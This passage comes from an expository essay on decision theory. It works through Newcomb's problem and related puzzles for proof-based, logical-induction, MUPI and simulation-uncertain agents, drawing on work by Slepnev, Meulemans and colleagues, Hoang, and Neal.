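The next difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem when the agent has more computing time than its predictor. Gary Drescher described the case informally, and Slepnev built a formal model of it. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* compares two versions, which use PA and a stronger system, ZFC. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory, and it proves that everything PA proves is true.

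In both versions, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that the agent takes both. It fills the box if it finds a proof of one-boxing and leaves it empty otherwise. The agent searches from the best outcome down, starting with $1,001,000.

| Agent's search | Predictor's search | Agent takes | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | PA, no limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
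| PA, no limit | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version the agent's search is finite, so a proof in PA can retrace it and show what the agent does. The predictor, whose search has no limit, will find that proof. The agent can prove this in ZFC, along with the fact that PA proves nothing false. So it proves that if it takes one box, that box is full. It can't prove that any act leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills it.

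In the second version, the predictor's search is the finite one, so PA can retrace it. If the predictor filled the box, PA proves that the box is full and therefore that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. The agent checks that outcome first and takes both. If the predictor left the box empty, PA proves that too. The best outcome the agent can then prove is $1,000 for taking both boxes, so it takes both again. The predictor can follow this short argument in ZFC without retracing the agent's search. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and therefore it leaves the box empty.

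The agent calculates the prediction before choosing, which puts it in the same position as when the box was transparent. It then treats the contents of the box as fixed whichever choice it considers, and it proves that taking one box leads to $0. An agent with less time would have had to reason about how the prediction depends on its choice.

A comment under the post partly defends the agent by pointing out that its axioms don't prove ZFC is consistent. The agent therefore has no proof that the predictor is reliable, and someone who doesn't trust the predictor may be right to take both boxes. This defence is fair to the agent in the table, but it makes the problem depend on which axioms the agent and the predictor have. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields $0 but doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000, when one might have expected it to prove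 both or neither.

Being predictable can be an advantage against such an agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human can't simulate the agent but writes 9 after hearing that it is a superb predictor. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

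With the transparent box, the agent could get the million by choosing a whole rule and ignoring the observation. Here it would have to ignore a result of its own calculations. *Embedded Agency* lists this as an open problem called logical updatelessness. It is difficult partly because the agent needs some of its calculations to find out what the payoffs are, so it can't ignore them all.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

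Ordinary probability theory gives every theorem probability 1 from the start, so an agent that knows its own program cannot be uncertain about what it will do. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted yet. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market where many simple programs trade on which statements will turn out true, and sets them so that no such program can make unlimited profits at limited risk. As the computation continues, the probabilities of provable statements approach 1.

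An agent that uses logical induction can know its own source code and still assign a nonzero probability to each of its possible actions, because it hasn't finished calculating what it will do. It can then compare the expected payoffs given each action without dividing by zero or proving that an action leads to a particular outcome. Probabilities also ease a related problem with trusting successors. By Löb's theorem, a proof-based agent can't prove that everything proved by a successor that reasons as it does is true, so it can't fully trust that successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch conditions under which several updateless agents would keep their way of deciding over time.

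The post "Troll Bridge" says the problem persists for an agent that uses logical induction and sometimes explores at random, but it leaves out the proof. If such an agent faces the bridge repeatedly, it may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time and apparently learning that crossing is safe. Then it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. Letting the agent's probabilities follow logic more loosely could block the proof, but its decisions would then depend on its being slightly wrong about logic, and would get worse as its beliefs improved.

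Logical induction doesn't make the agent logically updateless either. If the agent computes for long enough before choosing, it becomes nearly certain what the predictor did, and taking both boxes again looks $1,000 better than taking one.

Random exploration, which is meant to give the agent experience of acts it would otherwise never take, can also mislead it in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees the agent's usual choice but not its random ones, the exploratory rounds amount to the coin-toss experiment described earlier. An agent that usually takes one box will find the million on the rare occasions when it takes both, and will learn that taking both pays $1,001,000. Once it regularly takes both, the predictor foresees this and leaves out the million.

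## An agent unsure of its own code, or of which copy it is

An agent that searches for proofs can compare its acts only as long as it hasn't proved which one it will take. Several approaches build on this kind of ignorance. The agent treats its act, its program or even its location as something it doesn't yet know, instead of supposing that its program returns something it cannot return.

### Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals

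A logical counterfactual supposes that a fixed program has a different output, as in FDT. Counterfactual nonrealism is an alternative view, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Before it acts, the agent is unsure what it will do, so it can use material conditionals, the "if" statements of classical logic, and choose the act with the highest expected payoff it can guarantee. The proof-searching agents described earlier work this way.

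An agent can use these conditionals to choose only while its calculations are unfinished, which makes them hard to use for judging anyone else's choice. An observer with a faster computer may know from the start that an agent will cooperate with its twin. For that observer, every conditional about defecting is trivially true, so the observer can't use them to explain why defecting would have been a mistake. The approach is also vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, and the chicken rule that blocks them leads to the Troll Bridge problem.

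The second alternative lets the agent's source code depend on its policy, which is the set of acts it would take after every possible series of observations. Suppose a robot reads its own code, finds program A, and takes act X. Later it wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Program A returns X after those observations, so a robot that took Y would have been running some other program, B, and would have read B instead of A. On this view, the robot's mistake is to imagine a different act while keeping the observation "my code is A".

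The supposed world no longer contains a contradiction, but what the robot reads in the morning depends on what its policy prescribes for the afternoon, so the approach gives up the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier acts. But it blocks the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. A proof that the agent takes the $5 starts from the premise that its code is A, and an agent that supposes it takes the $10 no longer accepts that premise.

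### Newcomb's problem when the program can vary

Suppose a screen shows the agent the name of its program before it chooses. The predictor has scanned the program and predicted, with a 1% chance of error, what it does on seeing its own name. The actual agent runs program A, which always takes one box.

| Policy | Program | Screen shows | Act | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | A | A | One box | $990,000 |
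| Always both | B | B | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both if the screen shows A, otherwise one | C | C | One box | $990,000 |

When the agent sees "A", it can find out what two-boxing is worth by supposing a policy that takes both boxes on seeing its own program's name, such as "always both". That policy is worth $11,000, so the agent takes one box. Changing only its response to "A" would not work, because that gives the policy in the last row, and an agent with that policy could not be running A, which takes one box on seeing "A". It would be running C, so it would see "C" and take one box.

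The intervention do(F = g) gave the same two sums. It changed the rule but not the agent's observation, which was harmless when every agent observed the same thing. If an agent has read its own code, the intervention must change the observation too. Otherwise the agent supposes both that it runs one program and that it correctly read its own code as another.

An obvious worry is that a different program would require changes far into the past. If the program had been B, the programmers would have typed B, and something earlier would have led them to do so. Ultimately, the initial conditions, the laws of nature or some chance events would have to be different. Lewis's and Dorr's views on Ahmed's bets differ over these same options. Defenders accept that such changes are needed, but reply that no one has yet found a logical contradiction in any of the resulting worlds.

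The policy also doesn't determine which program would have replaced A. Many programs take both boxes, and Newcomb's predictor treats them alike, but predictors in other problems may not. Pearl's approach suggests the smallest change, a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. But a troll could blow up the bridge for agents whose code contains such an exception.

If the agent looks for the *most likely* alternative program instead, it may draw the wrong conclusion. In a repeated five-and-ten problem where going left has always paid $10, a program that now goes right probably comes from an unusual world, and in such worlds going right might pay $100. One version of the objection uses, for each number N, a program that goes right whenever it has done so in at most 1/N of its turns. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs are extremely rewarding, the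 program with N around 10 will probably look attractive. The agent might then keep going right a tenth of the time to resemble the lucky agent in that world.

This is only a sketch, because nobody has specified how the agent would assign its probabilities. Defenders answer that it would be even stranger for a program that maximises payoffs to choose the worse option. That is a good reply to someone who prefers logical counterfactuals. But the agent's estimate still reflects what kind of world makes agents go right, rather than what going right would achieve in the agent's actual world. The cosmic-ray example had the same fault, and defenders concede that their approach shares a lot with EDT.

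### One set of beliefs about the agent and its surroundings

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of agents that are uncertain about their own policy. Its framework, MUPI, extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the best acts for the resulting mixture. It doesn't regard itself as part of any of these environments. A MUPI agent instead assigns probabilities to "universes", each of which generates the agent's own acts as well as its observations.

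The agent updates these probabilities on what it does as well as on what it sees. To evaluate an act, it conditions on taking it, as EDT does. Suppose that it is about to play the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, and has these beliefs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 45% | 5% |
| Agent defects | 5% | 45% |

Given that the agent cooperates, the twin cooperates with probability 90%, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates.

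An agent could also hold independent beliefs about its own policy and its twin's, giving each a 50% chance of cooperating. All four cells would then have a probability of 25%. Cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2, so the agent would defect. An agent that follows CDT gets the same result from the original table, because it doesn't treat its own act as evidence about which universe it is in. In that table, the two acts are correlated through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in, and neither player causes the other's act in any universe.

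Meulemans and colleagues measure this coupling for a policy π and an environment ν by

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))]

where w is the agent's prior probability. The measure is zero if the beliefs are separate. For mutual cooperation in the table it is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits.

FDT needs someone to specify the links between an algorithm and its copies. In MUPI, the connection can come from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe whose inhabitants share code has a shorter description than one in which each runs something different, so it gets a higher prior probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that beliefs based on this kind of prior, called a Solomonoff prior, are always coupled. They also note that the measure doesn't distinguish similar algorithms from other sources of correlation.

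The model also includes the agent's own reasoning. For its predictions to converge to the truth, the agent must give some probability to the actual universe, which contains the agent making those predictions. Meulemans and colleagues construct suitable sets of hypotheses with reflective oracles and with a related device of their own. But the resulting agents are incomputable and must all consult the same oracle. Their predictions of each other agree only because the oracle fixes a consistent set of answers in advance.

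### How much of FDT this recovers

Meulemans and colleagues claim that MUPI captures some of FDT's core intuitions without logical counterfactuals. When an agent considers cooperating, it gives more probability to universes in which its program and any copies of it cooperate. It therefore acts as if it were choosing which universe to live in. Each supposition is possible from its point of view, because it isn't certain which program it runs.

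The claim holds for the twins and for the original Newcomb problem, but EDT already recommended the same choices as FDT in both. If a MUPI agent can see the million, it conditions on what it sees and takes both boxes, while an FDT agent takes one. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the MUPI agent keeps the $1,000 once it has reached the city. Meulemans and colleagues left out FDT itself and a version of EDT that evaluates whole policies, partly because both are hard to formalise in their setting.

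The two theories can also differ when a gene influences the agent's policy and the predictor tests only for the gene. In FDT's graph, no arrow runs from the algorithm's output to the gene, so FDT takes both boxes. A MUPI agent that doesn't know whether it has the gene can treat its own choice as evidence about the gene, and so take one box. MUPI replaces only FDT's treatment of copies, and only for agents that haven't yet observed the result.

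### Acts with almost no probability

Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every possible history a positive probability, so that it never conditions on an act with probability zero. They call this a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet the requirement.

Every act then has an expected payoff, but the payoff may depend on hypotheses that the agent hardly believes. Suppose an agent is 99% sure it is in a universe where it and its twin both cooperate, and assigns the remaining 1% to a universe where each tosses a fair coin to choose. If the agent conditions on defecting, only the random universe is left. Its twin cooperates half the time there, so defecting is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Cooperating is worth slightly less, about 1.995, because there is a small chance that the twin is choosing at random. The agent therefore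 defects, even though it was almost certain that both would cooperate.

If the agent instead gives a 0.01% chance to a universe in which both players defect, taking that probability from mutual cooperation, the value of defecting falls to about 1.98 and the agent cooperates again. Its decision therefore depends on a hypothesis that it considers very unlikely.

More experience may not help, since the convergence result covers only what the agent does and observes. An agent that never defects gets no evidence about what would happen if it did. It may even believe that any departure from its usual policy is a sign that it lives in a bad universe, which Meulemans and colleagues call a dogmatic belief. They show that for any deterministic policy and environment, some dogmatic beliefs make exactly that policy the agent's best response. This resembles the agent that takes the $5 because of a spurious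 proof, but it requires no logical paradox. Random exploration could expose the false belief, but it could also lead the agent to do something disastrous.

### One system that estimates and another that decides

A positive probability for every act is easier to justify if the part of an agent that estimates outcomes is separate from the part that chooses. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, by Lê Nguyên Hoang, divides an agent called Alice this way. Her epistemic system, Emma, calculates the expected payoff given each decision, and her decision system, Dan, makes the decision. Because Dan could still change after Emma inspects him, she gives every act a positive probability.

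In Hoang's version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega calculates a probability ω that Dan takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Emma believes that Omega started from the same prior probabilities as she did and has all her data and perhaps more. Her own probability p that Dan takes one box equals the average of the forecasts she thinks Omega might have made. The variance σ² of those forecasts is larger the more she expects Omega to know about Dan that she doesn't.

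For a given ω, the box is full with probability ω and Dan independently takes one box with probability ω. Both things happen with probability ω², which averages p² + σ². Dividing by p gives the first line below, and a similar calculation gives the second:

Pr(full | one box) = p + σ²/p

Pr(full | both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p)

The difference between them is σ²/(p(1 − p)). Emma prefers one box if this difference is at least the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 for the usual amounts. The table shows what happens when p is 50% and Omega's possible forecasts are equally likely.

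| Omega's possible forecasts | σ² | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 49% or 51% | 0.0001 | $500,200 | $500,800 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.01 | $520,000 | $481,000 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.2401 | $980,200 | $20,800 |

In these terms, Newcomb's problem is about how much better an outsider can predict Dan than Emma can, so the better choice can change as Emma learns more. Suppose Omega's forecast is always 1% or 99%, and Emma's probability that Dan will take one box rises. She prefers one box until that probability reaches about 98.999%. At 99% she knows as much as Omega, so the box is full with probability 99% whatever Dan does, and taking both is better by $1,000.

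If Omega is never wrong, ω is either 0 or 1 and σ² equals p(1 − p). The difference between the two probabilities is then 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so Emma prefers one box however sure she is of Dan's choice, short of certainty. At p = 1, when she is certain, the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no answer.

Separating the two systems doesn't guarantee that Dan can do what Emma considers best. Hoang proves this with a game in which Dan picks one of n boxes. Omega knows Emma's probabilities and puts the reward in the first box that she thinks Dan has at most a 1/n chance of picking. There is always such a box, and Emma can work out which it is. By her own estimate, Dan then has at least a 1 − 1/n chance of missing the reward.

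With two boxes, if Emma thinks that Dan has a 70% chance of picking the first, the reward is in the second. But if she expected Dan to follow her advice and pick the second box, Omega would have put the reward in the first. Emma's forecast works like the prediction fed to a counterpredictive device. Hoang concludes that choosing what Emma considers best is a property that a decision may have, not a procedure that an agent can always carry out. The proof does not apply to AIXI because AIXI's framework excludes payoffs that depend on the agent's uncertainty about its own action, though a Newcomb-like predictor can create such payoffs.

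### A predictor that runs a copy

Omega had data about Dan, but a predictor could also simulate the agent and see what it does. The agent might then be unsure whether it is the original or the simulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that this uncertainty makes CDT take one box, although CDT should still take both when the prediction is statistical.

In Neal's statistical cases, a predictor examines people, looks up facts such as their age or grades, and predicts their choices from how similar people have chosen. This is realistic, since modest accuracy is enough for CDT and EDT to disagree. Neal requires that taking account of the participant's private knowledge, including any early leaning towards one box, leave the predictor's accuracy given each choice nearly unchanged. This rules out cases where Emma knows as much as Omega. The participants also have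 ample time to think after the boxes are filled. No copy of them exists, so their deliberation can't affect the money, and Neal recommends taking both boxes.

He argues that a nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. Suppose there is one accurate simulation, and let s be the participant's probability of being it. If the participant is the original, taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000. If the participant is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. CDT therefore favours one box by

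1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s)

dollars. With one original and one simulation, s is naturally 1/2, and one box is better by $499,500. It remains better as long as s is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

Both acts are possible here, and CDT needs no logical node. But the calculation still changes one copy's act while holding the other's fixed, so it includes cases in which an accurate simulation fails to match the original. The agent's uncertainty about which copy it is leaves that mismatch in place but adds a possible causal path from its choice to the million, and the million is large enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing.

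The same reasoning extends to the transparent boxes if the predictor simulates how the agent responds to a full box. The simulation also sees a million, so the agent can't conclude from seeing the money that it is the original, and CDT again takes one box. The reasoning doesn't extend to the twins, because whichever twin the agent is, its act has no effect on the other's, so CDT defects. Neal endorses defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Meulemans and colleagues count cooperation between copies as rational.

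### What the simulation has to be like

Neal's argument relies on functionalism about consciousness, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Under that view, the simulation is conscious and its experience is indistinguishable from the original's. Someone who rejects functionalism could reason that they are conscious, so they must be the original and should take both boxes. But an accurate simulation of this person would reason the same way and also take both boxes, so the opaque box would be empty. For an agent that is itself a program, it may be enough to make the weaker assumption that the simulation receives the same inputs as the original, so the agent cannot tell which one it is.

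The calculation also assumes that the simulation counts the original's winnings as its own. A simulated participant will never collect any money, so if it cares only about what it will receive itself, it gains nothing from either choice. The only remaining consideration is the extra $1,000 the participant would get by taking both boxes if it were the original, so a CDT agent takes both. Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem make a participant's utility depend only on the money obtained and exclude concern for what other participants receive, so the simulation cannot one-box out of concern for the original as a separate participant.

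One could object that the simulation chooses before the boxes are filled, unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem. Neal anticipates this objection and argues that, if the scenario counts as legitimate, the agent should take one box. The argument also doesn't apply to every accurate predictor of a program. One of the proof-searching predictors described earlier used a short proof to predict two-boxing, without repeating the agent's search. Such a predictor doesn't run a copy that the agent could be, so CDT would take both boxes however reliable the proof was.

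### Several unreliable simulations

If each simulation is somewhat unreliable, the predictor may run several and combine the results. Neal shows that an agent may then do best by choosing at random. In an invented example that illustrates why, the predictor runs seven simulations, each with an independent 1% chance of recording the wrong choice, and predicts whichever choice the majority record. The agent is equally likely to be any of the eight copies, which are the seven simulations and the real agent.

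Suppose first that all the other copies are certain to take one box. A simulation's choice then matters only if exactly three of the other six record the wrong choice, which has a probability of about 0.0000194. If the agent takes both boxes, the expected loss from being a simulation is

7/8 × $1,000,000 × 0.0000194 × 0.98 ≈ $17

(The factor 0.98 allows for errors in recording the agent's own choice.) The expected gain from being the original is 1/8 × $1,000 = $125. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. But every copy can make this calculation, and if they all take both boxes, the original almost certainly leaves with $1,000.

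If each copy takes both boxes with a small probability x, randomizing independently, then close votes become more common as x rises, and each simulation's choice is more likely to decide the result. At x ≈ 1%, the expected loss from taking both boxes equals the expected gain, so the agent is indifferent. This policy wins about $5 more on average than always taking one box, because the majority vote is still almost always for one box and the original occasionally collects the extra $1,000.

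CDT alone doesn't lead the agent to this policy. If the other copies are certain to take both boxes, a single choice is again very unlikely to decide the vote, so taking both is consistent too. The agent has to compare rules that all eight copies would follow in order to see that the 1% policy is worth about $1,000,005 and taking both boxes about $1,000.
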